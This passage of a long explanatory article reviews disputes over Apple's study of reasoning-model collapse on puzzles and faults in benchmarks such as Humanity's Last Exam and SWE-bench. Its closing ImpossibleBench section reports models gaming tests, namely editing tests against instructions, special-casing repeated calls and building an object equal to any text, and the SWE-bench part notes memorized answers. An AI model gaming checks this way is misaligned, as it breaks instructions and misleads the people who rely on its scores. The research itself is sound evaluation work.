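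They propose, less convincingly, that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens they need. Models that complained about length overestimated by about 24 percent on average, while the others underestimated by 19 percent. But a 24 percent overestimate would put a 12-disk list at about 51,000 tokens instead of 41,000, still within a limit of 64,000. The researchers also asked for the estimate after the model had answered, so it may not match the model's estimate when it gave up.

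The MIT and Apple results can both be right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 often refused to write out a very long list of moves, and when they did write one, they tended to make a mistake early. Refusals could explain much of the failure on the largest towers, but not illegal moves in an eight-disk answer.

### Accepting a program instead of a list

Critics also proposed letting the model write a program that produces the moves, to avoid the length problem. In Lawsen's small trial with 15 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 each needed fewer than 5,000 tokens for the program, while listing the moves would take about 328,000. Lawsen concluded that the models' reasoning was intact.

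If Lawsen's unquantified claim of "very high accuracy" is correct, the trial shows that the models could write code for the algorithm. But asking for 15 disks did not make the task harder, because the same few lines of code solve a tower of any size. Apple's case also did not depend on whether the models could produce the algorithm themselves, because they failed even when the prompt included it.

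Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, ran a larger comparison on Apple's puzzles. They tested DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and two versions of Qwen 3, one with thinking and one without, and gave each model five attempts at each size. Besides asking for the moves directly, they tried three other methods:

- The model writes a Python program and a computer runs it.
- The model writes a program and then works through it itself, without a computer to run it.
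- The model spreads its answer over as many as five outputs, using a "scratchpad" to pass notes from one output to the next.

With Python, all four models solved every Tower of Hanoi they were given, up to 13 disks. With the other methods, none of them solved a tower of nine disks or more. R1 could therefore write a correct program every time but still fail on these larger towers when it had to work out the moves itself.

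The scratchpad test is the most direct evidence on whether the models ran out of room. Song and colleagues list an output limit of about 8,000 tokens for V3. An 11-disk answer takes about 20,000 tokens, which is too long for one output but would fit in five, and V3 still failed all five attempts. R1, with about 64,000 tokens per output, had enough room for 13 disks and also failed every time. The four models made 60 scratchpad attempts at nine, 11 and 13 disks, and all of them failed. On this puzzle, the experiment is evidence against Song and colleagues' own suspicion that the output limit caused Apple's results.

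The scratchpad did help on Blocks World. With nine blocks, R1 succeeded in none of five attempts without it and four of five with it. Lawsen estimates that a Blocks World solution takes only about two moves per block, so solution length can't explain the improvement. R1 may have benefited from writing down the positions of the blocks, or from the three worked examples that came with the scratchpad prompt.

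There are reasons to doubt some of the study's other results. Song and colleagues report that R1, using Python, solved River Crossing with 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs in four attempts out of five. But they also say they kept Apple's boat sizes, which make those crossings impossible, so the setup or the scoring must contain a mistake. No model solved any Checker Jumping puzzle by any method, even with Python and only three checkers of each color. That might mean the models could write a program for the Tower of Hanoi only because it is a common beginners' exercise, or the test might have another fault. The Tower of Hanoi results are easier to believe because they agree with Apple's results and with Lawsen's trial.

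### What a test with tools measures

Shojaee and colleagues argued that using a tool is not the same as understanding a problem. They also objected that the standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. This is a good objection for the Tower of Hanoi, because a model that has memorized the usual program will pass whether or not it could have worked out a solution.

Apple's researchers also used the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, to argue that a model could use a tool well without understanding the problem. In the thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese produces sensible replies by following a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. But Apple also asked the models to follow written instructions step by step when it put the algorithm in the prompt, so any objection the thought experiment raises to tool use also applies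 to that test.

Shojaee and colleagues also asked how a model that can't reliably follow a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. In Song's results, R1 wrote a working Tower of Hanoi program for sizes at which it could not list the moves. Tower of Hanoi code isn't complex, but the result shows that a model can write code for a procedure without being able to carry out the steps itself.

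Some evidence from outside the puzzles supports Apple's concern. *From Proof to Program* (2025) compares models with and without tools such as a code interpreter. Tools raised the share of correct final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points. But the models' written reasoning became shallower, and it became less coherent the more often they called the tool, a decline that a tester who checks only final answers would miss.

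Khan and colleagues found with River Crossing that a test with tools can still distinguish between models. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed with five pairs and a three-person boat, and sometimes declared solvable crossings "logically impossible". The solution is short, so this failure doesn't fit Khan and colleagues' own argument that the models ran out of room. With Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, solved the crossing by searching through the possible moves.

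The two models differed on a crossing with 20 pairs and a boat for four, which is too large for that kind of search. GPT-4o settled on a faulty plan, ran it and presented an invalid solution. The o4-mini model also started with a faulty plan, but it simulated the plan, found the error and switched to a method that worked. Khan and colleagues base this on a few saved ChatGPT conversations, which is little evidence of how often either model would succeed. The comparison does suggest a use for tools that Apple's researchers accept, since they write that tools become valuable when the model has to develop a program that is not already known.

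## Was the collapse a failure to reason or a build-up of small slips?

The models in Apple's study made wrong moves in the Tower of Hanoi long before they reached their output limit. A wrong move might mean that the model had no working method, or that it had one and slipped, as people do when adding up a long column of figures. Apple's scoring allowed no illegal moves, so even rare slips would spoil most answers that took hundreds of moves.

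### The multiplication rule

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, its slips are independent, and it never corrects them. The probability that it gets T moves right in a row is then p^T.

| Chance of getting each move right | 5 disks (31 moves) | 7 disks (127 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 28% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 88% | 77% | 36% |
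| 99.99% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. For a model to have an even chance of solving it, its error rate could be no higher than about one in 1.5 million moves.

Each extra disk roughly squares the success rate, because it doubles the number of moves. A model that solves 90 percent of towers of one size would solve about 81 percent of the next size up, then 66, 43, 19 and 3 percent. On a chart of success rate against number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model is no worse at any single move.

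DeepSeek's R1 results fit this pattern. It solved 18.2 percent of the eight-disk towers, so the rule predicts about 3 percent with nine disks. That is less than one success in 25 attempts, and Apple's researchers saw none.

A steady slip rate fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results less well. Claude almost never solved the eight-disk tower, and its first error typically came around move 40. A slip rate of 1.5 percent per move would explain both facts, since half of all runs would go wrong by move 46 and only 2 percent would finish. But at the same rate Claude would have solved only 63 percent of the five-disk towers, and it solved nearly all of them. It must have slipped several times as often per move with eight disks as with five.

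The rule's assumptions can fail in other ways too. Some moves may be harder than others. One mistake may also make the next more likely, for example if the model loses track of a disk and plans later moves around the wrong position. Either would make the real success rate differ from one calculated from an average move. A reasoning model may also check its list of moves and correct mistakes before answering. And Apple accepted solutions longer than the shortest one, so a legal but wasteful move did not necessarily make an answer wrong.

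### Switching off the randomness

Some critics suggested that random sampling caused the slips. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and Apple's main experiments set it to 1. Over thousands of tokens, sampling might eventually produce a wrong move to which the model had assigned a low probability.

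At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable token. Shojaee and colleagues ran R1 this way on all four puzzles, and it still collapsed. On Tower of Hanoi it failed at eight disks, one disk earlier than with random sampling. They concluded that random sampling was not the main cause of the collapse and even helped a little.

The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second has little evidence behind it. With the same prompt and no randomness, R1 should write nearly the same answer every time, so repeating the test adds almost no information. With sampling on, R1 failed about 82 percent of the time at eight disks, so one more failure with sampling off would be unsurprising. The number of sampled answers was also small. The 18.2 percent success rate can't come from exactly 25 answers, which would give a multiple of 4 percent, but 4 out of 22 would produce it.

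In Blocks World, R1 with sampling solved 44.1 percent of the four-block puzzles and did not collapse until 30 blocks. At temperature zero, it collapsed at four. Shojaee and colleagues say the collapse happens at roughly the same points with and without sampling, but that is not true of this puzzle. A four-block puzzle takes only a few moves, so a build-up of slips can't explain this collapse. Always taking the most probable token may have harmed R1's reasoning in some other way.

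The test also does not rule out another kind of slip, in which a small error in the model's internal calculation can make the wrong token the most probable one. Removing the random draws would not prevent such errors.

### Handing out the puzzle in pieces

If models fail because one long answer is too much for them, shorter answers should help. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and three colleagues in Madrid tested this in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position the model had reached. They ran ten trials at each tower size from three to ten disks. The success rate fell as the towers grew, and from about eight disks the model failed consistently, much as the models in Apple's study had.

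This is good evidence that output length isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't distinguish slips from a lack of method. Under the multiplication rule, splitting 255 moves into batches makes them no easier, because nobody corrects mistakes between batches. Ten trials is also a small sample. A model that succeeds one time in five would fail all ten about 11 percent of the time.

The Madrid team also had two copies of the model take turns and discuss the puzzle. The pair did worse, and began to struggle at just four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth between positions without getting closer to the solution. That is hard to describe as a slip, because the pair had no workable plan for solving the puzzle.

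Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, found the same looping when models didn't have to keep track of the disks themselves. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a tool that moved one disk at a time, blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. The models could also see all their earlier moves, but they collapsed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. When a model returned to an earlier position in the eight-disk puzzle, it continued as it had before about 40 percent of the time.

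Su and colleagues then compared the models' choices with those of two imaginary players, one that always makes the best move and one that picks a legal move at random. The comparison is simple because nearly every position in the puzzle allows three legal moves. As the towers grew, the models' choices became less like those of either player. The researchers inferred that the models were following fixed patterns, which worked on small towers but made them loop on large ones.

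This experiment supports Apple's interpretation more than any other Tower of Hanoi experiment does, because a model that cannot make an illegal move or lose track of a disk has few ways left to slip. But the evidence is limited, because Su and colleagues ran each test once and gave the tool to the standard models, not the reasoning versions. They only suggest that reasoning models might behave the same way.

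Working in steps may also have made the task harder in both studies. A model that recites the whole solution can follow a familiar pattern from the beginning, but one that starts from the middle has to work out which part of the plan it has reached. After a wasteful move, the position may not appear in the standard solution.

### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, researchers led by a team at Cognizant AI Lab got a language model to solve a tower of 20 disks without a mistake (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not write out long reasoning before it answers, and made a separate call to it for each move. The prompt contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position.

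Their system, called MAKER, also used voting. It asked for the same move several times and accepted the first answer to lead every other by three votes. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one rival, the system accepts the right answer with probability p^3/(p^3 + (1 − p)^3). At p = 0.99, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 moves, which gives roughly a one-in-three chance of finishing the tower. At p = 0.999, it goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the chance of finishing rises to 99.9 percent. Without voting, a model that is right 99.9 percent of the time has practically no chance of getting through a million moves.

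MAKER also discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a long answer was often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. About one in ten answers of more than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand short answers.

One result of the experiment supports the slip explanation. When Meyerson and colleagues gave a model a fresh prompt for every move, its error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. Claude's error rate in Apple's test rose with the number of disks, so the rise may have come from working through a long solution in one go rather than from greater difficulty in choosing each move. The comparison is imperfect because the models were different and only one of them had the strategy in its prompt.

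But the whole system made the million moves, so they don't show that GPT-4.1 mini could solve the puzzle alone. Over more than three million calls to the model, an ordinary program stored the position, passed it on, counted the votes and threw out suspicious answers. The prompt supplied the plan, and no call had to remember an earlier move or notice an earlier mistake. Apple had asked whether a model could do all of this itself in one run, and GPT-4.1 mini could succeed as part of MAKER and still fail that test at eight disks.

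Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, or finding a strategy, from execution, or carrying it out, and tested only execution. They point out that the models usually suggest the strategy used in the test when asked for one, but suggesting a strategy is different from sticking to it for 255 moves.

A few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one, so at a step where the model usually gives the same wrong answer, more votes make that answer more likely to win.

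### Small errors that add up

Raju and Netrapalli (2026) proposed a mechanism for the slips in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. A language model chooses each token partly through attention, which gives some earlier tokens more weight than others. In a long list of similar moves, the model should attend to a few tokens and ignore the rest, but it also gives the irrelevant ones a little weight, and the resulting error grows as the list gets longer. A small error doesn't change the model's choice, because the right token is still the closest match to what the model has calculated. Once the error passes a threshold, another token becomes the closest match and the model writes a wrong move.

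From this they derived a formula for the probability that a task of length c contains no mistake:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc^2)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r measures how noisy the model's calculation is, and q is roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and γ is the incomplete gamma function. The formula gives the chance that the combined error, made up of q random parts, stays below the threshold.

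Raju and Netrapalli tested it with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the first c moves of a ten-disk solution and explained exactly how to find each one. They also labeled the disks with random numbers so that a model could not copy a memorized solution. Accuracy fell as it had in Apple's study. The formula matched the decline well, but the multiplication rule fitted their data poorly.

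The table below shows how the two differ. The middle column uses the values that Raju and Netrapalli estimated for Gemini 2.5 Pro on this puzzle. The last column uses the multiplication rule, with a slip rate chosen to give the same result at 127 moves.

| Moves requested | Accuracy under Raju and Netrapalli's formula | Accuracy under the multiplication rule |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 98% | 72% |
| 127 | 52% | 52% |
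| 255 | 11% | 27% |
| 511 | 2% | 7% |

Accuracy drops more steeply when errors build up toward a threshold than when slips are independent. A model can be almost perfect at one puzzle size and fail most of the time two sizes later, using the same method. This pattern is closer to Claude's results between five and eight disks than the one independent slips would produce.

In this account, the error arises before the program picks a token, so it doesn't depend on temperature. If Raju and Netrapalli are right, Apple's temperature-zero result is expected and doesn't count against an accumulation of small errors.

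They present the good fit as evidence that the collapse is not a failure of reasoning. It is evidence, but a curve with two adjustable values can fit data for more than one reason. A version of the formula with uncorrelated errors fitted about equally well, and they preferred the correlated version mainly because its values were easier to interpret. They also put a method in the prompt so the models didn't have to find one. Apple had done that too, and counted the failure that followed as a failure to reason.

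One of their results supports Apple's complaint that models apply their strategies inconsistently as problems grow. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the model's errors were erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow one prescribed method, the formula worked again.

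Their values for R1 also suggest that familiarity matters. Extended to the 255 moves that an eight-disk tower requires, the formula gives R1 a success rate of about 0.2 percent, whereas R1 solved 18.2 percent of the eight-disk towers in Apple's test. The prompts differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but R1 may have done better in Apple's test because its training data included many solutions with the disks numbered in order.

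### The same mistake every time

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026), who work at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, examined which moves models get wrong. They gave several models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2, the best strategy for Tower of Hanoi and for Checker Jumping, and asked for every move and the resulting position. Then they compared answers written in one go with answers produced with a separate prompt for each move.

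Separate prompts generally worked better, even without voting. This contradicts the multiplication rule, under which it makes no difference whether the moves come in one answer or many. Models evidently make more mistakes per move in a long answer than on isolated moves. The result also differs from those in Madrid and in the study by Su and colleagues, where working in steps didn't help. The most likely reason is that Pushkin and Abbé supplied the strategy and showed the model only the current position, so it didn't have to reconstruct a plan and couldn't be misled by the history.

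On Tower of Hanoi, the errors were spread fairly evenly across moves. On towers of up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was no higher than 8 percent on any move. Voting works well under those conditions, which explains why MAKER succeeded. Most of the mistakes were wrong choices of move, even though the prompt included the strategy.

In Checker Jumping, by contrast, most moves were almost always right, but a few were wrong more than half the time. This happened to o4-mini with 12 or more checkers of each color, and to GPT-5.2 with 15. When they made these mistakes, the models usually chose the right move but copied the board incorrectly. In a long row of red checkers, o4-mini would leave one out, while GPT-5.2 would add an extra blue one. The mistakes recurred at the same positions, so voting could not remove them. The positions differed between models, which suggests that no move is hard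 for every model.

These errors are predictable, so they aren't random slips, but they don't show a failure to understand the puzzle either. Miscounting a row of identical symbols is a narrow weakness. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would reduce it, though they did not test this. Copying errors in long rows can't explain the earlier collapse of the models Apple tested in 2025, because those models had to list only the moves, not the boards, and they failed with as few as four checkers of each color.

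Pushkin and Abbé got past the difficult moves by having the model look ahead. When its answers disagreed, their system prompted it for the next eight moves from the current position and from the one before it, then compared the predictions. The model often got a move right when it reached it from an earlier position, even if it had got the same move wrong when starting there. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 checkers of each color, which takes 195 moves, in 76 percent of runs. It could not get beyond 11 of each color when it predicted each move in isolation. Like MAKER, their system supplies the strategy and checks the answers.

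### What newer models can do

Newer models get further on their own, though they still fail eventually. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* reported results in April 2026 on puzzles of increasing difficulty. Every model reliably solved the first two levels of Tower of Hanoi. The weaker models began to fail at the third level, and all except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed at the fourth. On a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth level, and no model solved the fifth.

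Both successful models date from late 2025, and stronger ones have come out since. The point of collapse therefore depends on the model and isn't fixed at the eight or nine disks Apple found. But we can't infer from the improvement alone why the earlier models failed, because either a lower slip rate or a better method would move the collapse to taller towers.

### Which explanations survive

Random token choices probably didn't cause the collapse, since R1 failed without them. Independent slips at a constant rate don't explain it either, because Claude slipped more often on taller towers, and models made more mistakes in long answers than on isolated moves.

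The best-supported explanation for the Tower of Hanoi results is that errors build up over a long answer, faster than the multiplication rule predicts. This accounts for the steep drop, the early first errors and the high reliability of single moves. It also explains why the models Apple tested did no better when the prompt included the algorithm, since knowing a procedure doesn't prevent mistakes in following it. Whether such mistakes count as a failure to reason depends on the definition of reasoning.

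A weaker version of Apple's claim also stands, that models can know a correct procedure and still not use it consistently. Models without a supplied strategy got stuck in loops even when they could not make illegal moves, and Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have changed how it added as the numbers grew. Inconsistent use of a procedure and an accumulation of errors may both have contributed to the same failures.

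A build-up of small slips can't explain the failures on short puzzles, however. A model that got each move right 95 percent of the time would solve the 11-move River Crossing puzzle in 57 percent of attempts, but Claude could not solve it.

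## What happens when a test contains problems that cannot be solved?

In June 2025, Apple researchers tested models on some river-crossing puzzles that have no solution and counted every attempt as a failure. Critics found this the easiest mistake in the study to prove. But the models also failed the version with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, so the impossible crossings explain only some of the failures on this puzzle.

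### Why six pairs cannot cross

In River Crossing, each actor has one agent, and all of them must cross a river in a boat that has limited seats and cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. A boat for two can take at most three actor-agent pairs across, a boat for three at most five, and a boat for four or more any number. These limits were known before Apple's study, and Lawsen cites a 2018 paper by E. A. Efimova for them.

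If there are agents on both banks, an arrangement is safe only when every actor is with his or her own agent, so each bank must hold only complete pairs. If all the agents are on one bank, the actors can be anywhere.

With six pairs and a boat for three, a crossing that splits the agents between the banks can carry at most three of them, which leaves at least three behind. Someone then has to bring the boat back. If all the agents who crossed return, the group has lost its progress. Otherwise, the boat must bring back one complete pair, since two pairs don't fit, which leaves at least four pairs waiting. After that, each trip over takes one pair and each trip back returns one. The group can only escape this loop by taking all the waiting agents across at once, but there are at least four of them and the boat holds three.

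With five pairs, only three agents would be waiting, and they fit in the boat. In general, with N pairs and a boat that holds k, at least N − k + 1 agents are waiting. That number can't exceed k, so N ≤ 2k − 1. A boat for four avoids the problem because two pairs can cross and one can return, so each round trip moves one more pair across.

Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for puzzles with two or three pairs and a three-person boat for all larger puzzles. A three-person boat can get at most five pairs across, so their puzzles with six or more pairs cannot be solved. Because the boat changes, the number of pairs also isn't a consistent measure of difficulty. Three pairs is the most that can cross with the two-person boat, while four pairs is below the limit for the three-person boat.

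A short program would have caught the mistake. Each of the 12 people and the boat must be on one of two banks, so the puzzle with six pairs has at most 2^13, or 8,192, positions. The program would start from the opening position, list every position one legal trip away, then every position one legal trip from those, and so on until it found no new ones. Only 380 of the 8,192 positions are safe on both banks, so the search would take a computer a fraction of a second. Apple's researchers had already written the harder part, a simulator that checked every trip against the rules.

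### What Apple's researchers conceded

In November, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the crossings with six or more pairs, though they never called them unsolvable. They argued that their main findings stand because performance mostly collapses from three pairs onward.

The researchers are right about where the collapse begins, since every crossing they deleted involved a larger group. But the deleted results had made the collapse look permanent. A perfect solver would also have scored zero on those crossings, so the zeros were not evidence of the models' ability. The study also could not show whether the models would have recovered on larger groups with a big enough boat.

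Lawsen went further and wrote that models received zeros "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems". That may have happened, but the comment gives no example of it. Apple asked the models how the group should cross and required a complete list of moves, which implies that a solution exists. Apple also left out answers in the wrong format, so it might have discarded a reply that called the crossing impossible and listed no moves, instead of giving it a zero.

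### Two studies disagree about three pairs

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, from a team in Madrid, repeated the experiment using only river-crossing puzzles that have solutions. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro puzzles with between two and 100 pairs and boats that held two, three or four people. They ran each combination ten times, using Apple's prompts with small changes.

| Pairs | Boat holds | Does a solution exist? | Models in Apple's study | Gemini 2.5 Pro in Madrid |
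|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Yes | Mostly failed | Solved with little effort |
| 4 or 5 | 3 | Yes | Mostly failed | Struggled, most of all with 5 |
| 6 or more | 3 | No | Scored as failures in June, dropped in November | Not tested |
| 6 or more | 4 | Yes | Not tested | Solved reliably, up to 100 pairs |

The result with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because the puzzle takes hardly any search when the boat holds four. The model only has to find one pattern, sending two pairs over and bringing one back, and repeat it until everyone is across, which takes 197 trips. Still, the result shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro could write out nearly 200 correct moves when the pattern was simple enough. The same model consistently failed at the Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks, which takes 255 moves, so the length of the answer can't be the whole difficulty there.

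Gemini's trouble with four and five pairs partly supports Apple. Those crossings are short and solvable, but Gemini had its lowest success rates on them despite using the most tokens. The Madrid team suggested that a puzzle is hardest near the point where it becomes impossible, because few solutions remain and each requires precise planning. This fits five pairs with a boat for three but not three pairs with a boat for two, which is just as close to the limit. Gemini had no trouble with that crossing, perhaps because the puzzle is so small. The team also describes crossings with more than five pairs and a boat for three as having many solutions, although by its own condition they have none.

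The two studies still have conflicting results for three pairs with a boat for two. The models Apple tested mostly failed this crossing, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found it easy. Gemini may have been the better model, or the changes to the prompt may have helped. Apple's researchers suggested that the web has few examples with more than two pairs, but that explanation is doubtful here because the well-known missionaries and cannibals puzzle, which they cite as related, has three of each and a boat for two. Running Gemini and the models Apple tested on the same prompt would show whether the model or the wording made the difference, but neither study did this.

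### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Most benchmarks don't allow such a complete check, because no program can list every possible answer to a question about chemistry. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 2,500 very difficult questions in many subjects from experts to make Humanity's Last Exam. In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI to check the exam's biology and chemistry questions against the published literature. About 29 percent had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The experts who originally reviewed the questions spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check the answers fully. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

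The exam's creators, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), replied with lower figures in *Humanity's Last Exam*, estimating that experts disagree with 15.4 percent of the answers overall. For their audit, students from leading American universities worked in full through two samples of 200 questions each. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18 percent, or 25 percent if one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed.

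Much of the gap between 18 and 29 percent may therefore come from the rule for counting errors. A single reviewer who disagrees with an answer may have missed the one old paper that proves it right, so counting every disagreement probably overstates the error rate. Requiring more reviewers to agree could miss real errors, since on a very specialized question only one reviewer may know enough to see the mistake. Even at the lower figure, nearly one in five answers in these subjects is in doubt.

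A team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba later rechecked all 2,500 questions instead of a sample. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. The team left a question unchanged only if reviewers were confident in both the question and the answer, and it classed questions that needed rare expertise as uncertain, so the other 73 percent of the exam cannot all be counted as faulty.

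The effect on scores is more informative. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. If those questions account for the whole gain, they make up very roughly a quarter of the exam, which is closer to FutureHouse's figure than to the 15.4 percent. But Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find and check errors. Although human experts made the final decisions, some corrections may have moved the answer key toward the answers models tend to give, which would raise scores even if those corrections were wrong.

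### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was itself an attempt to remove faulty problems. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and kept 500. Over the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. On 23 February 2026, it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

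The decision followed the audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required the code to be written in a particular way that the description didn't specify. In another 18.8 percent, they checked for features that the description never mentioned. One such problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs in a mathematics library. The description covered only one, but the tests checked all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

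Auditing the problems that a model fails is an efficient way to find tests that are too strict. But it misses tests that are too lenient, because the model passes those, and impossible problems that the model passes because it has memorized the published fix. The engineers found 82 faulty problems, so the full benchmark contains at least that many.

### How faulty problems limit a score

The effect of faulty problems on a score is simple to calculate. Let b be the share of problems on which the scoring rejects every answer that a model could reach by solving the problem as described. Let a be the model's success rate on the remaining problems, and g its success rate on the faulty ones. Its score is then

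S = a(1 − b) + gb

If a fraction b of a test's problems are faulty, a model that solves every sound problem and none of the faulty ones scores 1 − b, the highest score it can earn through ability alone. If the 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified were all impossible and the other 418 were all sound, that ceiling would be 83.6 percent, and a model that could solve 90 percent of the sound problems would score only about 75 percent. The best score was 80.9 percent. A model that reached it without passing any of the faulty problems could have gained at most 2.7 more points, even though the score is 19 points below 100 percent.

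If a model scores above the ceiling, it must have passed some of the faulty problems. It may have memorized the expected answers or found a way to satisfy the scorer without doing the task. If a problem is only nearly impossible, the model may have guessed correctly, for instance by choosing the function name that a hidden test requires. Scoring errors can also push a result above the ceiling. The reported result that DeepSeek's R1 solved river crossings with seven to 13 pairs and a boat for three is an extreme case, because those puzzles have no solution and the ceiling is zero.

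Even a score below the ceiling may include points that the model didn't earn. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 almost impossible problems, one of which required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly call for. In its intermediate steps, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software had added this parameter around version 4.1, which suggests that it had seen the release notes in training. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-problem test, and a total score doesn't show how the model got them.

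The best score on SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as the replacement, is above the test's estimated ceiling. On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI audited the test in July 2026 (date from Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed these more closely, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, while human engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of tasks were broken overall, which would put the ceiling at about 70 percent, roughly ten points below the best score.

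That calculation overstates the problem because some of the broken tasks are too easy. Their tests check so little that an incomplete solution passes, so these tasks don't lower the ceiling. OpenAI reports that the engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1 percent. Not counting these tasks as unsolvable raises the ceiling to about 75 percent using the engineers' figures and 77 percent using the agents'. The best model still passed at least 26 to 36 more tasks than these ceilings allow.

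It could have done so by guessing unstated details correctly, since a good programmer can sometimes predict what a project's developers would have called something. But memorization probably contributed. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with a note beside its SWE-Bench Pro score that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Outsiders can't easily find out how much memorization contributed, because OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone with a model's results could count how many broken tasks it passed.

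### A benchmark that is impossible on purpose

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made every task impossible so that the ceiling would be zero. They took programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, and had a language model change the tests to contradict the instructions. One version changes a single expected result, so if the instructions imply that a function should return 4, the test might require 5. In the other version, the tests require both 4 and 5. The researchers tell the model being tested to follow the instructions over the tests, and to stop and explain if the two conflict. In the formula above, b is 1, so the score is g, which the researchers call the cheating rate.

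They also checked their changes to the SWE-bench tasks by running the original human fix and an empty submission against each altered test. If either passed, the task was not impossible, so they removed it. This left 349 tasks. They could not run this check on the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks because those have no standard solutions.

Models from 2025 passed many of these tests. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9 percent of the LiveCodeBench tasks in which one expected result was wrong. Some models edited the tests, against the instructions in the prompt. Others counted how often the test called a function and returned a different answer the second time. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any text, so that two contradictory checks would both succeed.

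"Cheating" is sometimes an unfair word for this, because in their loosest prompt Zhong and colleagues told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, so it had to disobey one of the instructions. When the prompt left out the instruction to pass the tests, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85 percent of the time on contradictory LiveCodeBench tests. The strictest prompt, which told them to stop if a test was flawed, reduced the rate to 1 percent for GPT-5 and 33 percent for o3.

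The SWE-bench tasks also have a weakness, because they come from the benchmark whose descriptions OpenAI later found to be incomplete. If a description doesn't specify what a function should return, changing the expected result in the test doesn't clearly contradict the description, and a model that follows the test hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. The tasks with contradictory tests avoid this problem because no ordinary solution could pass both tests.

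Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Letting models end a task by asking for human help worked better for some of them. When Zhong and colleagues tried this, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tests fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's fell from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

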